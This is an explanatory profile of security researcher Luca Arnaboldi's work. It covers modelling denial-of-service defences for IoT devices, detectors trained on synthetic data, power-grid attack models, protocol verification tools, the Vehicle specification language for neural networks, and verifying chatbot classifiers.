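# Luca Arnaboldi: from security research to neural network verification at Birmingham

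## Newcastle: modelling attacks on connected devices

Luca Arnaboldi is Assistant Professor of Cyber Security at the University of Birmingham. His work combines computer security, formal verification and machine learning. His university profile page, *Dr Luca Arnaboldi*, lists his current research as the security of autonomous systems, explainable AI and the verification of machine-learning algorithms. The entry *Luca Arnaboldi 0001* in the computer-science bibliography dblp distinguishes him from two researchers in the field with the same name, one at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) and one at the Politecnico di Milano.

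Four terms recur throughout his work. A specification is a statement of what a system must do, such as "the sensor answers every request within two seconds", that is precise enough to check the system against. A formal model is a mathematical description of a system's states and the steps between them, in a form software can analyse. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. A proof about a model applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters set by training on data.

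### Training

Arnaboldi graduated from Newcastle University in 2016 with a first-class BSc. His June 2022 CV lists the subject as Computer Science with a specialisation in security, while the Birmingham page lists it as Computer Security. In October 2016 he began a PhD at Newcastle under Charles Morisset, with the chip designer Arm as industry partner.

He spent two autumns of his PhD as a research intern at Arm in Cambridge. In 2017 he analysed threats to the protocols that deliver new firmware (a device's built-in software) to small connected devices. By his own account, he found and fixed flaws and proposed a scheme to prevent the reuse of old updates. In 2018 he worked on formally verifying cryptographic protocols. According to his news page, he submitted his thesis on 13 December 2020, the day before he started a research post in Edinburgh, and successfully defended it on 28 January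 2021.

### What a client puzzle costs a sensor

The doctoral work began with denial-of-service attacks, which exhaust a device or network so that it cannot serve its users. In most of them, the attacker floods the target with more messages than it can handle. Small Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as sensors and smart-home appliances, are easier to flood than servers because they have little memory and computing power. Many also run on batteries, and receiving and answering messages both use energy. A sensor with an empty battery stays down until someone replaces the battery.

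One established defence is the client puzzle, which Stebila, Kuppusamy and colleagues describe in *Stronger difficulty notions for client puzzles and denial-of-service-resistant protocols* (2011). A client must solve a moderately hard problem before it gets access. Typically it feeds guesses into a hash function, which scrambles any input into a number of fixed length, until the output fits a required pattern. An attacker who sends a flood of messages must therefore do a large amount of computation.

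This is awkward for small devices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a puzzle takes about 1,000 hash trials. A sensor that manages 1,000 trials a second solves it in one second. An attacker's PC that manages 10 million a second solves it in a ten-thousandth of a second, so the puzzle barely slows the flood. To hold the PC to one message a second, the puzzle would have to take 10 million trials, and the sensor would then need 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, to send a single reading.

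Arnaboldi and Morisset (2017), in *Quantitative Analysis of DoS Attacks & Client Puzzles in IoT Systems*, asked at what point the defence does more harm than good. They modelled a network as a continuous-time Markov chain, in which the system jumps between states after random delays and only its present state affects what happens next. Each jump has a rate, and if the rates out of a state s add up to E(s), the probability of having left it by time t is 1 − e^(−E(s)t). At a total rate of one per second, the probability of leaving within the first second is 63%. They used PRISM, a program that analyses such models, to compute the results, and for the larger networks to estimate them from 100,000 random runs.

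Each device in the model has a battery, a message queue of limited length and a list of devices it can talk to. An ordinary, or "gentleman", device sends a message and waits for an acknowledgement or a time-out before it starts another exchange with the same partner, while a "rude" device keeps sending. The model represents the puzzle only as a drain on the battery and a delay, whose length K stands for the puzzle's difficulty. A device counts as denied once its own battery is empty or the devices it talks to have run out of power, and the network is down when every device is denied.

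In a network of nine protected devices and one rude one, harder puzzles did harm at first but helped later. At 80 seconds the network was more likely to be down with K = 20 than with K = 15, because the harder puzzle had used up more battery. Towards 200 seconds, throughput (the number of messages completed per second) was falling in the networks with easier puzzles as their devices failed, but it was still rising at K = 20.

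The paper's case study has four devices, A to D, of which C is the best connected. Arnaboldi and Morisset varied which of them used puzzles, ran each network for 100 seconds against one rude device, and ranked the set-ups by throughput divided by the probability of denial. A selection of their results:

| Devices with puzzles | Probability of denial, K = 5 | Throughput, K = 5 | Probability of denial, K = 15 | Throughput, K = 15 |
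|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.461 | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.687 |
| B | 0.496 | 0.741 | 0.465 | 0.718 |
| C | 0.901 | 0.844 | 0.959 | 0.663 |
| A, B and C | 0.887 | 0.685 | 0.996 | 0.514 |
| A, C and D | 0.956 | 0.548 | 0.997 | 0.241 |

Protecting A and D gave the best ratio at every difficulty. Every exchange with a protected device uses battery power, so puzzles on C, which takes part in much of the traffic, drained the network's batteries. Adding C to A and D at K = 15 made failure almost certain and cut throughput to about a third. In a longer run of 200 seconds, however, heavier protection began to bring a net benefit.

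Arnaboldi and Morisset conclude that puzzles can raise the likelihood of denial of service through battery drain alone. Their case study supports a narrower claim, that a badly placed puzzle is worse than a well placed one. It includes no network without puzzles, so it leaves open whether a badly placed puzzle is worse than none. The attacker sends no faster than an ordinary device, which makes it much weaker than the PC in the example above. The delays are also arbitrary values rather than measurements from a real device. An engineer could use the paper's procedure of describing the network, trying every placement in the model, and finding the device on which protection does the most good or the most damage.

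### A detector trained on modelled traffic

Client puzzles make the device do the work of defence. An intrusion detection system, software that monitors a network or device for signs of attack, can run on a more powerful machine elsewhere in the network. But it has to learn what attacks look like on that network. The most precise way to train it is to attack one's own system and log what happens. This is slow and disruptive, and some of the work has to be repeated whenever the devices change.

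Arnaboldi and Morisset (2019) tried to get the log from a model instead, in *Generating Synthetic Data for Real World Detection of DoS Attacks*, which they had presented at a workshop in 2018. This time they used a Markov decision process, which resembles a Markov chain except that some steps are open choices. Software can search for the choices that score best on a stated measure.

The model has devices, monitors and an attacker. Each device has a set of actions, such as sending or requesting a reading, and each action has a probability. The device's monitor tracks its battery, subtracting a fixed amount for every action and blocking any action that needs more charge than remains. The attacker's actions have no probabilities. PRISM searches for the sequence of attacker actions that empties the batteries in the least time, and a further score can reward unpredictability, which makes some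 of the modelled attacks harder to spot. The number of messages is a poor guide to damage. In a small worked example with three devices, one run drains the system after three messages at time 65, and another after five messages at time 61.

Each run of the model produces a trace, a list of steps with their times. Arnaboldi and Morisset labelled each step as normal or abnormal and used the traces as if they were logs from a real network.

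For comparison, they also built the real network, which consisted of two battery-powered sensors that exchanged readings over HTTP, the protocol of the web. They ran and modelled an attack with HULK, a flooding tool that makes each request look different. It picks a browser identity at random, fakes the page the request seems to come from, and adds made-up parameters to the address so that the server can't respond with a stored copy of the page. They estimated how much battery each action used by measuring the current the devices drew and using an online battery-life calculator.

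They then had three sets of training data: twelve hours of logs from the real network with the real attack, traces from the model, and a naive synthetic set of random behaviour. They trained a small neural network and a decision tree, which sorts an item by a series of yes-or-no rules. The training used 20,000 samples from each set, a tenth of them attacks. They tested both classifiers on a log of 100,000 samples from the real network. A fifth of these were attacks, of two types that appeared in neither the model nor the real training data.

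| Training data | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Real network under attack | 85.5% | 77% |
| Model traces | 79.7% ± 6.3 | 98.8% ± 0.6 |
| Random behaviour | 0.9% | near 50% |

Surprisingly, the decision tree trained on model traces scored more than 20 points higher than the same kind of tree trained on the real attack. Arnaboldi and Morisset attribute this to the randomness in the traces, which gave the tree a broader set of rules. They attribute the neural network's lower and more variable score to overfitting, with the network learning quirks of a small dataset. In a second experiment, they trained deep-learning classifiers on 100,000 modelled steps and reached 97.1%. They did not collect a real log of that size, which they estimated would take several days.

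The paper names the F score as its measure, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, but it reports the results as accuracy, so it is hard to know what the percentages mean. Four fifths of the test samples were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 80% on plain accuracy and zero on the F score. The 0.9% looks like an F score, since a two-way classifier with 0.9% accuracy would be nearly perfect if its answers were reversed. The "near 50%" expected from random data looks more like accuracy. The model-trained tree has a large lead on either measure, but if the figures are plain accuracy, the neural network's 79.7% is no better than never raising an alarm. The evidence also comes from two sensors and one modelled attack, and the paper does not identify the two attacks in the test.

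### From specification to detector

The thesis, which puts these pieces in order, begins with a survey that became *A Review of Intrusion Detection Systems and Their Evaluation in the IoT* (2021). Arnaboldi and Morisset reviewed 51 works on intrusion detection for connected devices and found that most evaluations measured only detection accuracy, followed no common method and left out usability. Little of the software was available for others to build on. Their own 2018 experiment, which reported a single column of percentages per classifier, could also be criticised for measuring only accuracy. To improve evaluations, they recommend a set of metrics by S. Etalle, who was also one of the thesis examiners.

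In *A methodology for the quantitative evaluation of attacks and mitigations*, Arnaboldi (2021) describes a pipeline for building attack detectors. The user writes one specification of the system, listing its devices, what each can do and which others it communicates with, and another of the attack. The pipeline combines them into a model, generates traces of normal and hostile behaviour from it, and uses the traces to train a detector for that one system. Arnaboldi calls this white-box detection because the detector derives from an explicit description of the system, whereas a black-box detector is based only on observed traffic. The attraction is speed, since a new network can have a detector from its first day. When a device joins, the owner edits the specification and generates new data.

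The method depends on how well the model matches the network. In *A Partial List of My Research*, Arnaboldi states the condition for a related version, named LISA: a trace of the model should match a trace of the actual system, and vice versa. For example, if the sensors downloaded an update every Sunday night and the specification omitted this, the detector would have no examples of such traffic labelled as normal and might raise an alarm every week. If the real devices accepted a maintenance command missing from the specification, the modelled attacker could never use it, so the training data would contain no example of its abuse. Errors in the battery figures would be subtler, because PRISM would work out the best attack on a device that does not exist and the detector would train on the wrong attacks.

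PRISM cannot detect any of this, since it only analyses the model it is given. Someone has to compare the model with the real network, as Arnaboldi and Morisset did for their two sensors. The method has the most potential for large networks whose devices join and leave, but these also take the most work to compare with a model.

### Power grids and protocols

Arnaboldi also did a good deal of work outside his thesis in these years, all of it on security except for two papers on futures markets. For *A Generic Methodology for the Statistically Uniform & Comparable Evaluation* (2020), he and Artur Sokolovsky trained classifiers on market data to predict whether a price would reverse at a given level or cross it. A follow-up, *Volume-Centred Range Bars* (2021), proposed another way of preparing such data.

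*Modelling Load-Changing Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) extends the use of Markov chains from sensors to the electricity grid. Its four authors, Arnaboldi, Czekster, Roberto Metere and Morisset, are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. The threat is a botnet, a large set of hijacked devices under one attacker's control, consisting of water heaters, air conditioners and other appliances that use a lot of power. When the attacker switches them all on at once, demand jumps beyond what the grid's controller can balance, and power plants disconnect to avoid damage.

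The modelled grid serves a city about the size of Glasgow, with demand scaled down from the British figures for 27 September 2019. It has four nuclear, five hydroelectric and six gas units, totalling 320 megawatts, and the botnet can add up to 30% to expected demand. Arnaboldi and his co-authors compared a day without attacks to a day with attacks under three versions of the controller, which called first on nuclear, hydro or gas. They built a separate model for each hour, making 96 in all, and each model with an attack had about 57 million states. The attack was most likely to succeed at 18:00, near the evening peak, whichever plants the controller called on first, although they had suggested that an attacker might do more damage at a quiet time such as mid-afternoon. Calling on hydro first gave the attacker the lowest chance of success over the whole day, though calling on gas first was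 slightly better at 18:00. Calling on nuclear first did badly.

That ranking follows closely from the inputs. In the model, a hydro unit starts and stops in under a second and recovers from an outage in 20 minutes, while a nuclear unit takes 40 minutes to stop supplying power and cannot recover within the hour. The authors took such values from whatever specifications they could find and warn that specialists may think them unrealistic. An operator would have to enter figures for its own plants before relying on the ranking.

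Arnaboldi's other subject was cryptographic protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other or agree on a secret key. *A Formal Model for Delegated Authorization of IoT Devices Using ACE-OAuth* came from his time at Arm. In it, he and Tschofenig modelled the framework that Seitz, Selander and colleagues define in *RFC 9200* for giving small devices permission to use a resource. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for a proof that a protocol has a stated property or for an attack that violates that property. An earlier analysis had already led to the removal of one part of the draft framework, the Client Token Protocol.

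Such tools need a model in their own language, which experts usually write by hand from a description in English and mathematics. Two experts may read the description differently and reach different verdicts. Arnaboldi and Metere (2019), in *Towards a Data Centric Approach for the Design and Verification*, proposed MetaCP to automate this step. The designer draws the protocol in a graphical editor, which saves it as a structured file, and a plugin translates the file for Tamarin. Metere and Arnaboldi (2021), in *Automating Cryptographic Protocol Language Generation from Structured Specifications*, added plugins that produce models for ProVerif, another verification tool, and working C++ code. The two researchers describe the work as an equal collaboration.

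MetaCP's file has almost no fixed meaning, and each plugin supplies its own. Earlier projects had instead looked for one intermediate language whose meaning would suit every tool. The main example is the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Alice picks a secret number x and sends g^x, and Bob picks y and sends g^y, both modulo a public prime. Alice then computes (g^y)^x and Bob computes (g^x)^y, which give the same shared key. In the file, a label marks this kind of exponentiation. On reading the label, the Tamarin plugin can switch on a built-in theory, the ProVerif plugin writes out the equation that makes the two keys equal, and the C++ plugin fills in the arithmetic from a software library. From one file, Tamarin confirmed that the protocol can run to its end, ProVerif confirmed that both sides finish with the same key, and the compiled program exchanged a key between two machines.

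Proving either property establishes little about security. Diffie-Hellman in this form is open to a well-known attack in which someone sits between Alice and Bob and agrees a separate key with each. The ProVerif check misses this attack because it assumes an adversary who only listens. To show the attack in either tool, a user has to edit the generated model by hand. The 2021 version generates no checks for secrecy or authentication, and its editor handles only two parties. Metere and Arnaboldi also cannot prove that a translation preserves the protocol's meaning, because the file alone does not fully define that meaning. They accept that trust in a result depends on the plugin being correct or, for now, on an expert reading its output.

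## Edinburgh: the Vehicle language and a proof about a self-steering car

In December 2020 Arnaboldi became a research associate at the University of Edinburgh, working on the security of autonomous systems. From August 2021 he was also a visiting scholar at Heriot-Watt University, in the same city, where he led a team building a self-driving research car. AISEC's poster about the car, *What Does the Future of Safe, Secure and Reliable Autonomous Driving Look Like?*, describes how to build it by stripping the inessential parts from a one-tenth-scale racing car and adding a computer and sensors. Arnaboldi presented the poster at the Edinburgh Science Festival in April 2022. That year he also stepped in to run the University of Edinburgh's master's course on secure programming, and won a staff award for it.

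In January 2021 he began collaborating on Vehicle, a language for writing specifications of neural networks. Its compiler translates these specifications for other software.

### The AISEC project

Vehicle came out of AISEC (AI Secure and Explainable by Construction), a project funded by a UK public body, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). According to its website, the project aimed to develop a general method for turning a policy, such as a law or a safety standard, into a property that software can check in an AI system. Its two application areas were autonomous vehicles and chatbots. Heriot-Watt led the project, with Edinburgh and Strathclyde as co-hosts. Its academic partners included the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and its industrial partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft Research and the automotive company HORIBA MIRA.

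The three universities advertised five postdoctoral and three doctoral posts in *AI Secure and Explainable by Construction* (2020), for work from September 2020 to August 2023. The University of Edinburgh's *AISEC* page gives a later end date, 31 December 2024, but another of the university's pages gives August 2023. Both pages list two EPSRC awards, of about £456,000 and £382,000. The total may be higher, because the first Vehicle paper acknowledges three grant numbers.

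Arnaboldi was almost certainly employed on AISEC, on its security side. The AISEC team page lists him as an Edinburgh research associate and, unlike one other member, does not mark him as outside the grant's official funding. At the AISEC (2021) workshop he gave the project's talk on security, about attackers of self-driving cars, while two colleagues presented the plans for Vehicle. His CV likewise lists the security of autonomous systems as the first duty of the Edinburgh job and gives his role on Vehicle as "collaborator".

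### Who made Vehicle

The main account of the tool, *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025), ends with a statement of who did what. Matthew Daggitt and Wen Kokke wrote the software, with help from Robert Atkey of Strathclyde, who works on type systems, and Natalia Slusarz, a doctoral student at Heriot-Watt. Daggitt was a Heriot-Watt researcher who had maintained the standard library of Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, since 2017, and Kokke was a specialist in programming languages. Daggitt, Kokke, Atkey and Ekaterina Komendantskaya, the Heriot-Watt professor whose laboratory led AISEC, did the conceptualisation and analysis "with help from Arnaboldi". The statement does not list him under implementation or writing.

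Arnaboldi was also fourth of five authors on the earlier *Vehicle* preprint (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022), the first on the language, and according to dblp he was last of five on a 2023 paper about the compiler, *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers*. His place in the author lists doesn't show how much he did. The best evidence is the 2025 statement, which describes a supporting role in the ideas.

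### Two kinds of prover and the gap between them

Two kinds of software can help prove that a car steered by a neural network will never leave the road, but neither is enough on its own.

A neural network verifier proves that a trained network has some property for every input in a region, or looks for an input that breaks it. The best ones can handle networks with up to millions of neurons. But a verifier works only with the numbers going into and out of the network, so it can't represent a road or prove anything about a journey with no fixed end.

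In an interactive theorem prover, a person builds a proof and the machine checks every step. This works well for roads, winds and endless journeys, which mathematicians have long had ways of reasoning about, but neural networks are difficult because a prover needs a great deal of memory to represent even a small one. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside such a prover had a few hundred neurons.

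A verifier's result about the network is hard to join to a proof about the car because the two use different numbers. Networks learn best from inputs in a narrow standard range, so programmers convert meaningful quantities, such as a distance in metres, into unitless ones. This conversion is called the embedding. The verifier's result is about the converted numbers, while the proof is about metres. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for linking the two.

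Neither verifiers nor theorem provers are built to close this gap. A verifier cannot reason about arbitrary calculations in the embedding. In a theorem prover, the user would have to write the condition on the converted numbers by hand, and an image network may have tens of thousands of inputs. In practice, people write the specification three times, once for training, once for verifying and once for proving, and rely on their own judgement that the versions agree.

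Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof into three statements. Let s be the conventional part of the system, f the trained network, e the embedding, and u the conversion of the network's output back into meaningful terms. The complete controller is u∘f∘e, which applies the embedding, runs the network, and converts the output back.

| Statement | In words | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| For every h, Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)) | The system is safe with any controller that has property Φ | A controller that meets a certain inequality keeps the car on the road |
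| For every g, Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u∘g∘e) | Any network that meets condition Ξ gives a controller with property Φ | The inequality in metres follows from one in converted numbers |
| Ξ(f) | The trained network meets condition Ξ | The verifier finds no input that breaks the converted inequality |

A person proves the first in a theorem prover, Vehicle supplies the middle one, and a network verifier proves the last. The user writes Φ and the embedding in meaningful units, and Vehicle's compiler works out Ξ.

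### Keeping the car on the road

The example, adapted from a problem by Boyer, Green and Moore, is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes it sideways, and the wind's speed can change by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line to within 0.25. At each step the controller receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns c, a change in the car's sideways velocity. The car starts on the centre line with no wind and no sideways movement.

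The proof needs the controller to satisfy one inequality whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25:

|c + 2x − y| < 1.25

The expression 2x − y predicts the car's next position if it repeats its last movement. If the last reading was 0.5 and the current one is 1, the car has moved by 0.5, so the forecast is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. This already allows for the current wind, which contributed to the last movement. Adding c gives the forecast after steering, which the inequality requires to be less than 1.25 from the centre. For these two readings, c must lie between −2.75 and −0.25.

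Sensor error and wind can make the car miss that point. Each sensor reading can be off by up to 0.25, and the current reading counts twice, so the errors add up to at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. A shift in the wind before the next step adds at most 1. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 from the centre, so it is still on the road.

A car within 3 of the centre produces readings within 3.25, so the inequality applies again at the next step. The proof is by induction, so it covers journeys of any length. It holds for any controller that satisfies the inequality, however the controller works.

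The simple formula c = y − 2x would also work as the controller. It makes the steered forecast exactly zero every time, so this car doesn't need a neural network. In the 2022 preprint, Daggitt and colleagues used a network with over 20,000 nodes and called its size "complete overkill", and in 2025 they described the example as a toy scenario. The car can also change its sideways velocity instantly by any amount, which no real car can do. The researchers suggest that a more realistic controller would have other goals, such as passing through set points, but that the proof that the car stays on the road would keep the same form.

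### One specification, three uses

The Vehicle specification for the car is about twenty lines long. It declares the controller as a network with two inputs and one output, without describing its internals. It then gives the conversion, the permitted readings and the inequality, all in metres. An engineer who knows about cars but not about machine learning could check it.

The compiler first uses this text in training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Vehicle turns the inequality into an additional loss that measures how far the network is from satisfying it. With readings of 1 and 0.5, an output of c = 1 gives a steered forecast of 2.5, which is well over the limit and adds a penalty, while an output of −1 gives 0.5 and no penalty. This method is called differentiable logic, and Vehicle has several versions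 that calculate the penalty differently.

Training like this makes a network more likely to meet the specification but can't guarantee it, because a network with a small loss on the sampled readings may still violate the specification on readings between them. To get a guarantee, Vehicle passes the trained network to a verifier called Marabou.

Marabou searches for numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities, so Vehicle uses it to look for readings that break the rule. The conversion for the car adds 4 to a reading and divides by 8, so that the range from −4 to 4 becomes 0 to 1. The limits of the permitted readings, −3.25 and 3.25, become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If a and b are the converted readings, then x = 8a − 4 and y = 8b − 4, and c + 2x − y becomes c + 16a − 8b − 4. This can be too high or too low, so there are two queries. One searches for a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625 that make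 c + 16a − 8b at least 5.25, and the other for a and b in the same range that make it at most 2.75. If neither has a solution, the controller satisfies the inequality for every permitted pair of readings. If Marabou does find a solution, Vehicle converts it back into metres, so that the engineer can see which readings break the rule.

In this example, translating across the embedding gap takes one line of arithmetic. For a network with thousands of inputs, nobody could reliably do the same translation by hand. Vehicle can do it, but only if someone can write down a specification and an embedding. Arnaboldi and several of the same colleagues found in their work on chatbots that this is much harder for language.

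In 2022, Marabou took about 20 seconds to answer the two queries on a mid-range laptop. It can handle only linear constraints, in which variables are multiplied by constants and added up, so it cannot check a rule about the square of the velocity. It also cannot check a rule that mixes "for every" with "there exists", such as a requirement that for every reading of one sensor there is a reading of another that makes the car brake. Vehicle has to reject such specifications because it does not extend what Marabou can prove.

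When the compiler rejects a specification, it should help the user find the offending part, which may be hard to spot because some specifications run to more than 300 lines. Arnaboldi co-wrote the 2023 compiler paper on this problem. A type checker normally confirms that each part of a program receives the right kind of data. Vehicle runs its type checker a second time with different rules, which track whether each expression is linear. If the specification fails, the steps the checker took amount to a proof of why, and the compiler turns this proof into an error message.

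A more awkward limit is that the proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, while a computer stores each number in between 4 and 32 bits and rounds it to fit. A network that stays just under 1.25 in the proof could go slightly over it when it runs. Rounding has caused errors in verifiers too. Daggitt and colleagues list this as an open problem.

The third use is in the theorem prover, which was Agda for the original car proof. Vehicle writes an Agda file that declares the controller as a function with unknown contents and states the inequality as a fact about it. The induction argument can then use that fact like any other. Agda calls Vehicle to confirm that Marabou has verified the fact, rather than checking it itself. Agda may recheck a file several times a minute, and running Marabou each time would make it unusable, so Vehicle looks up a stored result. With the result, it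 keeps a hash of the network file, which changes if the file does. If someone retrains the network, the hashes no longer match and the Agda proof fails until they verify the new network.

The final theorem therefore depends on software that Agda can't inspect. Marabou, Vehicle's translation and the stored file must all be correct. In 2022, someone could also edit the property in the generated Agda file without Vehicle detecting the change. By 2025 the team had proved in Agda that the translations for training and for Marabou were correct and expressed the same property, but they had not done this for the export to theorem provers. They hope verifiers will eventually produce certificates, which are records of the verifiers' reasoning that a theorem prover could check.

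I still consider the car proof a real advance for 2022, when other work inside theorem provers dealt with networks of 10 or 20 nodes.

 The comparison is with proofs that held the whole network inside the prover, which Vehicle avoids doing.

### Changes since the 2025 paper

Vehicle has online tutorials and a manual. In an announcement about a robotics training centre at Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh, AISEC (2024) reported that the tool was helping to train PhD students.

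The larger changes came in 2026, in work without Arnaboldi. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) extended Vehicle's export beyond Agda to three more provers: Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, an industrial system with users in finance. They repeated the car proof in all four. Supporting each prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of new code in the compiler, compared with about 60,000 for the parts that deal with training and verification.

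Agda turned out to be a poor choice for this kind of problem because its standard library has no real numbers. Vehicle has to use fractions instead, which is sound only for networks that avoid functions such as tanh. Only Agda and Rocq can consult Vehicle's stored results, so in Isabelle/HOL and Imandra the proof would still pass after someone had retrained the network. Proofs in all four provers depend on the Vehicle compiler being correct. Daggitt and colleagues accept this risk to keep the network outside the prover, and argue that it is low because the language is so small.

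Several verifiers share a query format called VNN-LIB, whose first version did not precisely define what a query meant. *VNN-LIB 2.0*, by Roy, Antony and colleagues including Daggitt (2026), supplied a precise definition.

The main case study in the 2026 work is a medical device that gives doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the patient's age, weight, temperature, white blood cell count and current level of the drug. The level changes continuously and depends on every earlier dose, so the proof needs calculus, for which Rocq has good libraries. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely. The training data came from simulation, so the result applies to a model of patients and not yet to a device in a hospital. *Vancomycert* (2026), a separate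 case study on certified drug delivery, uses a single Vehicle specification for both the Marabou queries and the Rocq export. The same specification works for every patient because the user enters the patient's fixed details when compiling it.

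## Verifying a chatbot's recognition of the question "are you a robot?"

Arnaboldi began his work on language at Edinburgh, alongside Vehicle, and continued it after he moved to Birmingham. Marco Casadio of Heriot-Watt University led the work, with funding from AISEC and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The aim was to prove that a chatbot will recognise when a user asks whether it is a machine.

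Casadio wrote the main paper with Tanvi Dinkar, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Arnaboldi, Matthew Daggitt, Omri Isac, Guy Katz, Verena Rieser and Oliver Lemon. Isac and Katz were at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and most of the others were at Heriot-Watt. The preprints contain no statement of who did what. Arnaboldi was sixth of seven authors on the first paper in 2022, second of eight on the software paper in 2023, and fourth of nine on the main paper.

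### Regions without sentences

People can ask whether they are talking to a robot in endless ways, such as "Are you a robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?", so no list of test questions can be complete. A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but only if the inputs are numbers. In the systems Casadio's team studied, an embedding model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, placing sentences with similar meanings close together. A small classifier then uses the numbers to decide whether the sentence asks if the speaker is talking to a robot. The team verified only the classifier because embedding models were too large for verifiers (BERT, a common one, has about 110 million parameters).

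The embedding gap is wider here than it was for the car. Vehicle could turn any converted reading back into metres, but most points in the embedding space do not correspond to any sentence. Verifiers usually check a small cube around a known input, meaning every point whose coordinates each differ from the input's by at most some number ε. This works for images because a slightly altered image is still an image, but a cube around a sentence may contain no other sentence.

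In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) measured how severe this problem was. Their embedding represented each sentence with 384 numbers, or dimensions. They used ERAN, a verifier that computes the range of values each part of a network can take and may fail to reach an answer if those ranges are too wide. The largest cubes it could verify had ε = 0.001, while the closest sentences in the dataset were about 0.05 apart.

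They also tried one large box around all the robot questions in the training data. It contained about 7% of the test sentences that were not robot questions. Trimming the box or splitting it into smaller ones excluded these sentences, but ERAN still could not verify any of the boxes. The team verified two boxes, one containing six questions and the other three, only after compressing the embedding to 30 dimensions. The three questions were all "who am i chatting with?", once as written, once with a typo and once without the question mark.

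### Building a box from rephrasings

*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library that builds regions from variations on real sentences. The library takes a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and applies simple rules that delete a word, swap the word order, introduce typos or change the tense, as in "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?" It then embeds the original and its variations and draws a box around them. In each of the 30 dimensions, the box runs from the smallest value among these versions to the largest.

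Such a box can be mostly empty. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the versions lie close to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (10, 10). An upright box around them has an area of 100, but with the axes turned by 45 degrees, the same points fit into a strip about 14 long and perhaps 1 wide, with an area of about 14. ANTONIO therefore rotates the data first, so that the directions in which it varies most line up with the axes. A convex hull, the tightest shape with no dents around a set of points, would fit better but takes far too long to compute in so many dimensions.

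The library exports the networks and regions in the standard formats that verifiers read. The team used it to create safeNLP, which in 2024 became the first language benchmark in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists safeNLP among the benchmarks that one competing verifier attempted.

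### Proved regions and covered sentences

The main paper, *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), turned this into a general method. Its latest published version appeared online in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* on 2 April 2025.

The paper argues that researchers should report two percentages together. Verifiability is the share of regions for which a verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer at every point. Generalisability, which does not depend on the classifier, is the share of a set of new rephrasings whose embeddings fall inside the regions. It equals |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₗ)| / |V|, where V is the set of embedded rephrasings and S₁ to Sₗ are the regions.

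The baseline experiment used 3,400 questions from R-U-A-Robot, a public dataset of questions about whether the speaker is human. These included 680 ambiguous questions, which the team counted as robot questions as a precaution. They repeated the experiment with 989 medical questions, which a chatbot might need to recognise to avoid giving medical advice. For these they also used Polyjuice, a language model, to rewrite whole sentences. The classifier had only two layers and was about 94% accurate on both test sets.

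| Questions | Region around each question | Verified with ERAN | Verified with Marabou | Rephrasings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | not reported | 1.95% |
| Robot | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot | Box from word changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | not reported | 0.09% |
| Medical | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
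| Medical | Box from rewritten sentences | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

The tiny cubes scored very well on verifiability, but the medical ones contained only 10 of 11,209 rephrasings. In 30 dimensions, making a cube's sides ten times longer multiplies its volume by 10³⁰. The larger cubes contained far more sentences, but verification mostly failed on them.

For the robot questions, the word-change boxes had about the same average volume as the larger cubes, but Marabou verified more than six times as many of the boxes, and the boxes covered more rephrasings. Shape must therefore matter as well as size. For the medical questions, the boxes were easier to verify than the larger cubes but covered hardly any more rephrasings.

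The 47.67% comes from a test on 144,500 robot rephrasings, all produced by the rules for typos and word changes, so none was a truly new way of asking. The figure also counts every box, including the large majority that neither verifier could prove anything about, so it is not the share of rephrasings with a guarantee.

### Training for verification

The team then trained classifiers to do better inside the regions. In adversarial training, a program takes a point in a box and moves it slightly in the direction that makes the classifier's answer worse. If the point leaves the box, the program moves it back inside. The program repeats these steps, and the classifier learns from the resulting points as well as from the original sentences.

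With Marabou, verifiability rose from 11.69% to 45.12% on the robot word-change boxes and from 61.57% to 82.24% on the medical sentence boxes. Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point in each case. Another verifier, αβ-CROWN, reached 88.41% on the same medical boxes and network. By contrast, simply adding the matching kind of rephrasing to the training data barely changed the robot figure and lowered the medical one to 38.22%.

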